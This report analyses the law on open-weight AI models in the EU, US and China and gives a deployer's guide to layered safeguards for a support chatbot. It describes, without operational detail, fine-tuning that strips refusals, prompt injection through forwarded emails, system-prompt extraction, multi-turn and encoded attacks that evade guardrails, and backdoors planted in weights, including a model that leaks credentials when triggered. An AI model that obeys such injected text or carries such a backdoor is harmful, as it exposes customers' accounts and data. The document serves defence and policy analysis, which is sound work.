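EU rules cover "general-purpose" models. The European Commission normally includes a model in this category if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of these models must keep technical documentation for the authorities and tell companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers outside the EU need a representative there.

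None of these duties requires a model to refuse anything. A developer could publish a model without safeguards and still comply, as long as the model stayed below the threshold for "systemic risk".

### The open-source exemption

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare either kind of documentation or appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, because published weights reveal little about the data used to train the model. The 2026 amendments to the Act left this exemption unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

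To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it, and the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission's guidelines rule out research-only licences and those that require extra permission above a certain number of users. Mistral Large 2 has a research licence, and Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 requires separate permission from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so neither seems to qualify. The guidelines accept proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, so a developer could forbid the use of its model for weapons without necessarily losing the exemption.

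The exemption deprives deployers of less information than it does the authorities. The developer must still publish usage information that covers the model's capabilities and limitations, which is what deployers need most. But it no longer has to keep a file on the model's training, testing and evaluation results for the authorities.

### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The EU justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and are already fairly transparent. Transparency doesn't make a very capable model less dangerous, however, so the exemption ends when a model has "systemic risk". The Act presumes this for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of training compute is

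C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. DeepSeek V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or a third of the threshold. A strong open-weight model can therefore escape the presumption if its training was efficient. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk, because of its capabilities or its reach.

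Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A developer can contest the classification by arguing that its model is less capable than the compute figure suggests, but under the guidelines it can't cite the model's safeguards. This is sensible for open-weight models, because a classification based on refusals would no longer be valid once someone removed them.

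These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Older models, such as Llama 3.3, have until 2 August 2027. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to recall a model from the market, but a recall would do little about copies people had already downloaded.

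### What the Code of Practice asks of open-weight releases

Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to systemic-risk models and says that signatories will often need safeguards at least as good as the state of the art. The chapter calls for safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. It lists staged access as an option, in which the developer first withholds the weights and monitors how people use the model. Developers have to protect the weights from theft only until they publish them.

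The fine-tuning requirement is hard for open-weight developers to meet, because no known defence reliably prevents fine-tuning from removing a model's refusals. A developer that wants to comply with the Code therefore has to show that the risk would be acceptable without refusals, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss, or keep the weights private.

The Code demands less of developers after a model's release. Özcan and colleagues report that it acknowledges how hard open-weight models are to monitor once they are public. It encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model.

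Four of the eight developers whose open-weight models Cisco tested in 2025 are on a September 2026 copy of the European Commission's list of signatories: Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The other four, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, are not. Meta has said that it won't sign, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties as signatories, but must explain how they meet them and can expect more requests for information.

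### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who changes a published model can become its provider. Under the Commission's test, this happens if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses compute as an indicator, and the modifier becomes a provider if the modification took more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

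Llama 3.3, whose refusals the Financial Times removed in less than ten minutes, shows how far this is from the cost of removing safeguards. The model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

original training ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

threshold ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ / 3 = 2.1 × 10²⁴

Even if the newspaper had used a powerful data-centre chip that performs 10¹⁵ calculations per second, the ten-minute removal would have taken at most 6 × 10¹⁷ calculations. The threshold is about 3.5 million times higher, and the same chip would need about 67 years to reach it.

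A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original compute can use a fixed threshold. For a model without systemic risk, this is one third of 10²³ floating-point operations, more than 50,000 times the compute used in the ten-minute removal. Larger fine-tuning runs also fall short. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so a modifier of Llama 3.3 would need to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach a third of the original compute. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens when they tried to restore dangerous knowledge to their filtered models.

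Compute is a reasonable measure of how much a company has added to a model's abilities but a poor measure of how much risk it has added, because removing the refusals from a very capable model could increase systemic risk considerably while using almost no compute. The European Commission's general test could arguably cover such a change, even though its compute threshold doesn't. However, the Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they pass the one-third threshold. Its guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

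A lower threshold would impose paperwork on thousands of companies that fine-tune models for ordinary work. It would hardly affect someone who anonymously uploads a model with its safeguards removed, and the duties wouldn't apply to that person anyway if they weren't acting commercially. A narrower rule for people who deliberately remove safeguards from systemic-risk models would address the problem better.

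The guidelines make those who extensively modify a model responsible partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such changes will affect the risk. Removing refusals is a small, cheap change that the original developer can foresee, so the developer of a systemic-risk model should presumably include it in its own risk assessment.

### Deployers and high-risk systems

A company that builds a product on a downloaded model is usually the provider of the resulting AI system, even though someone else is the provider of the model. For most products, this brings few duties. A shop with a customer-service chatbot, for example, mainly has to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI.

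Much more is required of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. Their providers need risk management, human oversight and adequate accuracy and security, among other things. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer takes on these duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
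- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

The third case is the easiest to fall into. For example, a company might buy a general office assistant built on an open-weight model and then use it to rank job applicants. Because the assistant's supplier didn't intend that use, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover high-risk ones.

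The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave companies more time to prepare for these duties, which the original Act set to begin in August 2026, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

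### A ban that mentions refusal training

The same regulation added a ban on marketing in the EU any AI system intended to make realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026, a date the Slovenian regulator AKOS also gives. It also covers systems that weren't designed for this if they foreseeably and repeatably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban applies to complete systems, so its effect on a text-only language model is limited.

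The European Union lists refusal training and data cleaning among the possible safeguards, along with filters, usage restrictions and ways to report abuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and account for foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". Providers therefore have to consider jailbreaks, though it is less clear whether they have to consider changes to the weights. Removing refusals is a technical modification, but it is hard to call it significant if a beginner can do it in minutes.

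When someone gets around the safeguards, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures, and what is reasonable depends partly on whether the release was open-source. This allows for the fact that an open-weight developer can't repair other people's copies, but it also means the law requires less of a developer that gave up control. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to make the forbidden material, so accidental outputs don't count.

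### Liability for defective products

The AI Act gives companies duties but doesn't provide compensation for people who are harmed. That is partly covered by the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Under the directive, manufacturers have to pay for damage caused by a defective product even if they weren't negligent.

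Under the European Union's directive, software is a product, whether it runs on a device or as an online service, and AI system providers count as manufacturers. Information and source code are not products. The directive doesn't specify whether a file of weights alone is a product, but a finished application that contains the weights is clearly software and therefore a product.

The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside commercial activity, as the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* explains. The privacy association IAPP (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial, even if the software is free of charge. A university that publishes a research model is probably exempt, but courts will have to decide whether a company acts commercially when it gives away a model to attract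 customers to its cloud service.

Suppose a company sells a home assistant built on a free model, and a fault in the model causes the assistant to delete a customer's family photographs. The directive covers the destruction of personal data, and the company is liable for the whole product, including components it got for free. The model's developer may also be liable if it supplied the model commercially and the model itself was defective, but the customer can't claim from a developer that supplied it non-commercially. Under the directive, manufacturers can't exclude their liability by contract, so a disclaimer wouldn't protect either the company or the developer.

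It also does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when a third party's act also contributed to the damage. If a hostile message had hijacked the assistant, the company could still have to pay if the weakness the message exploited made the product defective. The argument that someone else's deliberate act ends responsibility is therefore weaker here than in ethics.

A person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes its manufacturer. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also increases the risk. This test doesn't depend on compute, so it covers a ten-minute modification more easily than the AI Act does. But a careful developer will have foreseen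 that people remove refusals, so a modifier could argue that the change wasn't substantial. The directive also usually won't apply to a hobbyist who gives away a model with its refusals removed.

### European dates

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for those developers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
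| After 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive, for products placed on the market from then on |
| 2 August 2027 | AI Act duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death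 or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The law covers open weights because its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy. Publishing weights therefore carries the same duties as offering the model as a service. These are mainly disclosure duties: a developer must explain how it handles the risk that someone will misuse its model, but doesn't need the state's approval to publish. The requirement to secure weights applies only to unreleased ones.

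SB 53 places almost no duties on people who modify another company's model. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or means to use, enough computing power to pass the law's threshold, and removing a model's refusals takes far less. The law also excludes some harms from its definition of catastrophic risk, including harm from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form elsewhere. This exclusion resembles a test of marginal risk, but it counts only sources other than foundation models, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's open-weight model gives it too.

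New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach, focusing on very large developers and published safety frameworks. It sets a stricter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Both laws are useful for making large developers explain their decisions to publish models, but they would not cover an efficient open-weight model trained with less compute, or nearly all modified versions of any model.

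### Federal guidance and powers

Federal rules require less. President Biden's 2023 executive order set safety standards and reporting requirements for advanced AI, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. That month NIST published a second draft of its voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In it, NIST advises developers to estimate how people might misuse a model before they deploy it, and to consider how much risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. NIST also warns that developers have few ways to limit the sharing and modification of a model once its weights are widely available.

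WXXI News reports that House lawmakers watched a demonstration of stripped models in late April 2026, and that Representative Andy Ogles called it frightening how readily available they were. The clearest federal law in this area, the Take It Down Act of 2025, covers what people publish, whichever model they used. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required many online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

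The government can act faster through export controls, at least against closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its Claude models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. An open-weight developer could not have disabled its models this way. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk from open-weight models, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

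American courts have addressed chatbots more than published weights. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the company behind a chatbot app to proceed over a teenager's death. This suggests that an AI application can be a product in American law too. But the company ran the app itself, so the decision gives little guidance about a developer whose model someone else has downloaded and changed.

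### China's rules for public services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Özcan and colleagues observe that the measures apply to both open and closed models, and focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing advanced models for new abilities.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services bind organisations that provide these services to the public in China, including through an API. They don't cover research and development that isn't made available to the public. A company that offers a service based on Qwen or DeepSeek must stop illegal output when it finds it, retrain the model or take similar steps to keep it from recurring, and act against users who break the law. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and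 register their algorithms.

These duties suit deployers and hosts that run models, and DeepSeek has them for its own app. The Measures don't clearly cover publishing weights, especially for users abroad. They also forbid political content such as incitement to subvert state power, so a model that satisfies Chinese regulators may refuse questions that deployers elsewhere want answered, yet still help with an exploit.

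### Licences and use policies

A licence can forbid things that the law allows, but only for people bound by it. Many open-weight models come with standard software licences. DeepSeek R1 uses the MIT licence, and Qwen3 and gpt-oss use Apache 2.0. Meta and Google have written their own terms for several models:

| Licence | What it forbids | What a modifier must do when sharing the model |
|---|---|---|
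| MIT | No particular use | Keep the copyright notice and licence text |
| Apache 2.0 | No particular use | Keep the notices and mark the files it changed |
| Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 | Weapons, malware and other listed uses; removing safety measures | Pass on the licence |
| Google's terms for Gemma 3 | Listed harmful uses; circumventing safety filters to break the policy | Impose the same restrictions on recipients |

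The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences both let anyone remove a model's refusals and sell the modified version. Apache 2.0 requires whoever modifies the model to mark the changed files, but not to disclose that the refusals are gone. OpenAI adds a short usage policy to gpt-oss that asks users to obey the law, which they are already required to do.

Meta's policy forbids intentionally removing safety measures, so anyone who publishes a version of Llama 3.3 without them appears to be in breach. Google's terms allow it to restrict, remotely or otherwise, any use that breaks its policy. But Google can't restrict a copy on an offline computer, and thousands of models with their safety measures removed remain available on Hugging Face.

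Licences are difficult to enforce. The developer has to find whoever modified the model, who may be anonymous or in another country. Someone who received the model from a third party may never have accepted the terms. It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights, since an automated process produces them. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on contract law, which generally binds only those who agreed to the terms. Chinese military researchers reportedly used Llama despite Meta's ban, which led Özcan and colleagues to consider the public availability of weights a more pressing concern than licence terms.

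The EU's Code of Practice doesn't rely much on licences either. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that the Code's copyright section requires closed-model developers to prohibit infringement in their use policies, while open-source developers only need to warn users in the documentation.

Restrictive licence terms are still useful against companies with a reputation and assets to lose, and they give a host a clear reason to take down a file. But they can also discourage legitimate work. A researcher who removes Llama's refusals to study how they work might breach the same clause as a criminal, and researchers are more likely than criminals to avoid the work because of it.

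### Duties and gaps

| Party | Main duties | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | EU: documentation, copyright policy and training summary, with testing and risk reduction for systemic-risk models. California and New York: published safety frameworks and incident reports from the largest developers | No general duty to train refusals into a model; a recall can't reach copies already downloaded |
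| Modifier | Licence terms, if any. EU: duties as a model provider above one third of the original compute; liability for substantial modifications it markets | Removing refusals costs millions of times less than the compute threshold; free, non-commercial sharing escapes product liability |
| Host | EU: a way for people to report illegal content. US: removal of reported intimate images by many platforms. China: control of output and users, if the host runs models for the public | A stripped general-purpose model is not illegal in itself |
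| Deployer | EU: telling users that they are dealing with an AI, full duties for high-risk systems, and liability for defective products it sells. China: control of output and users in public services | High-risk duties don't begin until December 2027; ordinary uses have few specific rules on safeguards |
| End user | Criminal law and licence terms | Nobody can observe private use on the user's own computer |

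## How a deployer can divide and apply safeguards

For an ordinary product such as a support chatbot, the law leaves most decisions about safeguards to the deployer. Suppose a broadband company downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on old support chats and connects it to tools that look up accounts, change addresses and issue refunds. It expects 10,000 legitimate chats a day. (All figures about this company are invented.) A hostile customer may try to get harmful content, money or someone else's details out of the chatbot, and someone may have altered the model before the company downloaded it. The company can protect itself against both, but it has no control over people who run their own copies of the same model.

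### Choosing a model

Cost is a common reason to choose an open-weight model. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* reports that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase run Chinese open-weight models in production, and that these models cost 60% to 90% less than American alternatives.

The company should also check how a model behaves under the attacks it is likely to face. Because this chatbot can act on accounts, one of the most serious is prompt injection (the agent hijacking that CAISI tested). For example, a customer might forward an email from a fraudster, and the model might follow instructions hidden in it.

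Models differ widely in how well they resist this. In December 2026 the testing company Gray Swan published a comparison in which attackers had up to 15 attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that they compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones. Gray Swan (2026) does private evaluations for AI labs, but says that it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It also developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, whose model still came last.

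A deployer may still be able to use a model that scores poorly. Alice, which sells training against simulated attacks, reports that the AI company AI21 used this training on the same Nemotron model and raised its resistance to prompt injection by 41 points. Alice's test may differ from Gray Swan's, so one can't simply subtract 41 from 94.3. If the gain is even roughly right, a deployer with the skills to retrain a model can repair a serious weakness in it.

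The deployer is responsible for choosing the model, and the developer is responsible for publishing the test results and known weaknesses that the deployer needs to make an informed choice.

### Proof of origin

After choosing a model, the company needs to confirm that the file it downloaded is the one the developer published. Microsoft and NVIDIA's joint paper on open-weight models puts this step before any testing and advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Scovetta (2026) announced the paper for Microsoft in October, in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*.

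The usual method is a digital signature. The developer uses a mathematical function to compute a short fingerprint of the model file, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The company computes the fingerprint of its copy and checks it against the signature with the developer's public key. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so a match shows that nobody has altered the file since the developer signed it.

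Testing can't replace this check, because a backdoor may stay hidden until its trigger appears. The security company ProjectDiscovery planted one in a small Qwen model, using a public dataset and a rented chip. When the trigger appeared while the model was running in a coding tool, the model leaked the project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe created a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Security companies benefit from alarm about such attacks, but Microsoft's researchers have also shown that small changes to a model's weights can plant a backdoor. *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that they had not seen anyone use their technique outside the laboratory.

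A signature doesn't show what the developer itself put into the model. F5 Labs, the research arm of another security company, points out that most developers don't disclose their training data, so a buyer can't rule out a deliberate fault. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise recording the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

The file can also be dangerous to open. Developers have often distributed models in a format called Pickle, which can run hidden code when someone loads the file. Hugging Face's Safetensors format avoids this problem. Hosts can also scan uploads, as Microsoft does for some models on its Azure cloud. However, VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* notes Microsoft's warning to customers that no scan catches everything.

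The developer should therefore sign the model, the host should scan it and keep the signature with it, and the deployer should verify the signature. A deployer can also pay a supplier for part of this work. NVIDIA, for example, signs the models it packages and sells for companies to run.

The developer's signature no longer matches once the broadband company fine-tunes the full model. The company then has to sign its own version and record which original it came from. If it trains a LoRA adapter instead, the developer's signature still matches the original weights, and only the adapter needs a new signature.

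### Testing before and after each change

Fine-tuning and compression can both weaken a model's refusals without anyone noticing, so a deployer should run the same tests on the model as downloaded, after fine-tuning, and again after compression. If the model answers 6 of 300 harmful requests as downloaded and 45 after fine-tuning, the deployer knows that fine-tuning weakened its refusals.

The test set should include attempts to misuse the account tools, as well as ordinary support questions, which show whether the chatbot refuses legitimate requests. The company also has to test the chatbot with its prompt, filters and tools in place. Microsoft's *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry* likewise recommends testing a model as part of the complete system.

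Even a perfect result is limited evidence. If a model withstands all *n* independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is about

3/n

With 300 attempts, the limit is 1%. A company can tolerate a 1% rate of rude replies more easily than a 1% rate of refunds to fraudsters, so it needs to test the refund tool with far more attempts. The limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

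Whoever changes the model should do this testing, which here means the broadband company. If the company had bought a fine-tuned model, the seller should have tested each change, and the company should still test the final product. Running the model on its own also gives the company an advantage, because nobody else can change the model after the test. An opinion article, Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, observes that an update to a closed model can force a customer to repeat hundreds of internal tests on the provider's schedule.

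### The system prompt

The system prompt tells the chatbot to discuss only the company's services, to use a polite tone and to pass complaints to staff. It works well against accidental misuse, such as a student asking for help with an essay. It is weaker against a hostile customer, because the model receives both the company's instructions and the customer's messages as text and may follow the customer's messages instead.

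Chang and colleagues recommend a strict system prompt for each use, with wording to stop users from overriding it. The deployer should follow that advice but assume that customers will eventually read the prompt, since Cisco's attacks often extracted system prompts even from closed models. The prompt therefore shouldn't contain passwords or fraud rules. The deployer should be responsible for the prompt because only the deployer knows what the chatbot is for.

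### How guardrail models work

Filters are the next protection against a hostile customer. The simplest ones search for forbidden words or patterns such as card numbers. A guardrail model, usually a small language model trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable text, can also filter by meaning.

The broadband company would run each customer message through the guardrail before it reaches the main model, and each reply before the customer sees it. The guardrail returns a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe", or a score. If the score passes a threshold, the company's software blocks the text or transfers the chat to a person.

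Many guardrail models check for a fixed list of harms, such as violence, weapons and sexual content. That list won't cover everything the company worries about. For example, a polite message that gives one customer's address to another might pass.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a policy that the deployer writes. The company could forbid replies that contain the address, phone number or bill of anyone except the logged-in customer, or that promise a refund above €50. It would add a few borderline examples. The guardrail receives the policy and the chat together, reasons about whether the chat breaks the policy, and returns a verdict. If the company later raises the refund limit, it can edit one sentence of the policy without retraining the guardrail.

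This reasoning takes time and computing power. A deployer might run a small guardrail on every message and send only the doubtful ones to the model that reads the policy. The outside supplier should maintain the guardrail and publish its error rates. The deployer should be responsible for the policy and the threshold, and check that the guardrail is running.

### How well guardrail models perform

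The best independent comparison of guardrail models is *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), which tested ten models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Allen AI on 1,445 prompts covering 21 kinds of attack. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best, classifying 85.3% of the prompts correctly.

Qwen3Guard was right 91.0% of the time on prompts from public benchmarks but 33.8% of the time on new ones, and all ten models did substantially worse on new prompts. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into the guardrails' training data. The new prompts may also have been harder. Either way, a deployer can't rely on a guardrail's score on a public benchmark. Two of the guardrails sometimes produced harmful content instead of blocking it. The broadband company's software should therefore stop a message unless the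 guardrail returns a valid "safe" label.

The kind of attack matters as much as the choice of guardrail. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), the detection rate of Meta's Llama Guard 4 ranged from 49% to 100% across five attack methods that don't depend on the target model. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models and found them vulnerable to requests encoded to hide their meaning. A support chatbot can avoid some of this problem by rejecting encoded text, since customers have little reason to send it.

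*TRACE* also found that Google's ShieldGemma models and an older version of Llama Guard wrongly blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. Other tests produced much lower rates of false alarms:

| Guardrail and source of the rate | False alarms | Blocked per 10,000 legitimate messages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, *GuardrailAgent* | 0.1% | 10 |
| PromptGuard, *GuardrailAgent* | 0.6% | 60 |
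| OpenAI Moderation, *GuardrailAgent* | 2.2% | 220 |
| Llama Guard, *HE-Guardrail* | 1.8% | 183 |

The last rate comes from *HE-Guardrail* (2026), in which Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts. Both *GuardrailAgent* and *HE-Guardrail* promote new methods, so their researchers have a reason to make existing guardrails look bad. But *GuardrailAgent* reports more false alarms for its own method (1.6%) than for Llama Guard 4, so its figure for Llama Guard 4 is fairly credible. False alarm rates vary enough between sets of prompts that the company should measure them on its own chats. If it uses gpt-oss-safeguard, it should also measure detection on those chats, because Young's comparison included no OpenAI model.

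Multi-turn attacks are particularly hard for guardrails to catch. *SafeDream* (2026) explains that a standard guardrail scores each turn separately, so it detects an attack only once harmful content has appeared. For example, a fraudster could ask for another customer's details piece by piece without sending any obviously suspicious message. Guardrails that read the whole conversation should do better, but *HE-Guardrail* cites research in which they remained substantially vulnerable, especially when the attacker adapted.

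### The arithmetic of layers

If a share *p* of attacks gets past the model and a filter stops a share *s* of those, the share that still succeeds is

p × (1 − s)

Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded 87.0% of the time against Llama 3.3 and 25.9% of the time against the small Gemma 3 model. If a filter stopped an assumed 80% of the successful attacks, the rates would fall to 17.4% and 5.2%.

The real success rate will probably be higher, because suppliers usually measure detection over all attacks, including easy ones that the model would have refused anyway. Suppose the filter catches 800 of every 1,000 attacks and misses 200. If its mistakes are unrelated to Gemma's, about 52 of the 200 will succeed against Gemma, which is the same 5.2%. But the filter and the model are both language models, possibly with similar training, so a disguise that gets past one may get past the other. In the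 worst case, all 200 missed attacks also succeed against Gemma, and the success rate is 20%.

| Assumption about the filter | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 87.0% | 25.9% |
| Stops 80% of successful attacks | 17.4% | 5.2% |
| Misses 20% of all attacks, all of which fool the model too | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Stops 33.8% of successful attacks | 57.6% | 17.1% |

In the third row Gemma loses all of its advantage over Llama, so two safeguards that miss the same attacks may protect little better than one. The last row uses Qwen3Guard's accuracy on new prompts to roughly estimate how well a filter might work against an attacker who doesn't reuse published attacks.

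A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate chats would stop 100 of the broadband company's customers every day. If the 1% applies to each message instead, and a chat contains eight messages, the share of chats with at least one false alarm could reach 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, which would be 770 customers a day. The actual number should be lower because false alarms will tend to cluster in the same chats.

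### Tool permissions

The company can avoid shared blind spots by using ordinary software to limit what the tools can do. The account tool should take the customer's identity from the login and ignore any account number the model supplies. Then, even if an attacker controls everything the model writes, the tool will open only the attacker's own account.

Limits on refunds reduce the damage from attacks that succeed. If 17 of 100 fraud attempts get past the model and the filter, a €50 limit on each refund keeps the loss to €850. With a €500 limit, it could be €8,500. The company might also ask the customer to confirm an address change through the phone number already on file, and leave account closures to staff. These rules work equally well against a hostile customer, an email with hidden instructions and a model that makes a mistake.

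Chang and colleagues go further and advise against connecting a model's output to automated services where it could affect security. Taken literally, this advice would rule out the refund tool. It seems too strict for small, reversible actions, but it is sensible for anything the company can't undo.

The deployer has to be responsible for these permissions because the tools belong to it. A developer can train a model to ask before acting, but the developer can't know how much money a broadband company can afford to lose on a refund.

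### Rate limits, logs and human review

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each conversation has a 5.2% chance of success and attempts are independent, ten conversations give a 41% chance of at least one success. If the company blocks the account after three suspicious conversations, that chance falls to 15%. If the chance of success is 17.4% per conversation, the same limit reduces the overall chance from 85% to 44%. Attackers can open more accounts, but that is harder here than on a public website because each account needs a broadband contract. The deployer should set limits for its own customers, and a host that runs the model should also limit each company that uses its service.

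Logs help the company recognise an attack spread over many chats and later reconstruct what happened. They should contain the messages, the filter's results, the tool calls and the version of the model that replied. They will also contain customers' personal data, so the company should restrict who can read them and delete them when it no longer needs them. The company should keep logs even if a host runs the model, since the host may not see what the tools did.

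Someone then has to review the alarms. Suppose the chatbot gets 10 attacks and 10,000 legitimate chats in a day, and the filter catches 80% of the attacks but wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate chats. It will flag 8 attacks and 100 legitimate chats, so only about 7% of alarms will be real. At three minutes each, the 108 alarms will take a reviewer more than five hours.

This company can afford that, and its reviewers can also help blocked customers directly, so a false alarm causes only a short delay. Staff should also approve refunds above the limit. A company with no support staff has to choose between more false alarms and more successful attacks.

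### When an attack succeeds

Before launch, the company should write a plan for when a fraudster gets through. It should be able to switch off the refund tool within minutes while the chatbot keeps answering simple questions. It can then close the attacker's account, check the logs for similar cases and tell affected customers.

If a recent change to the model caused the problem, the quickest fix is to return to the previous version. The security trade site NHIMG recommends documenting how to do this and who approves each change. A company that runs an open-weight model can keep every earlier version, but it has to watch for newly reported weaknesses itself. It should also report serious faults to the developer and the host, which can warn other companies.

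### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance compared with Cisco's

Microsoft and NVIDIA list 30 specific risks of open-weight models in five groups: cybersecurity, data protection, harmful content, people's interaction with AI, and bias. They argue that a system's risk depends heavily on its use and the safeguards around it, not just on its openness.

Like Cisco, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend filters on input and output, limits on use, and repeated checks after launch. They also give a good reason for relying on controls outside the model, which is that a deployer can update a filter faster than a developer can retrain and redistribute weights.

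The two sets of advice differ most on where to begin. Microsoft and NVIDIA start with the origin of the model file, which Cisco's 2025 list of best practices doesn't cover. Cisco says more about the finished application, including system prompts, narrow uses and the dangers of automation. The difference partly reflects the scope of the first Microsoft and NVIDIA paper, since Help Net Security reports that later ones will cover the applications built around a model. The broadband company could use the Microsoft and NVIDIA advice to guard against a tampered file and Cisco's to limit what its refund tool can do.

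All three companies sell products or services that their advice makes more attractive. Cisco sells AI security products, and its list recommends "third-party" guardrails, though a company with the skills could run a free one. Microsoft sells cloud hosting and security software, and The Decoder argues that a wide choice of open-weight models on Azure gives Microsoft's customers fewer reasons to leave. NVIDIA sells the chips that run these models and promotes its own guardrail software, so it benefits if businesses feel safe using open-weight models.

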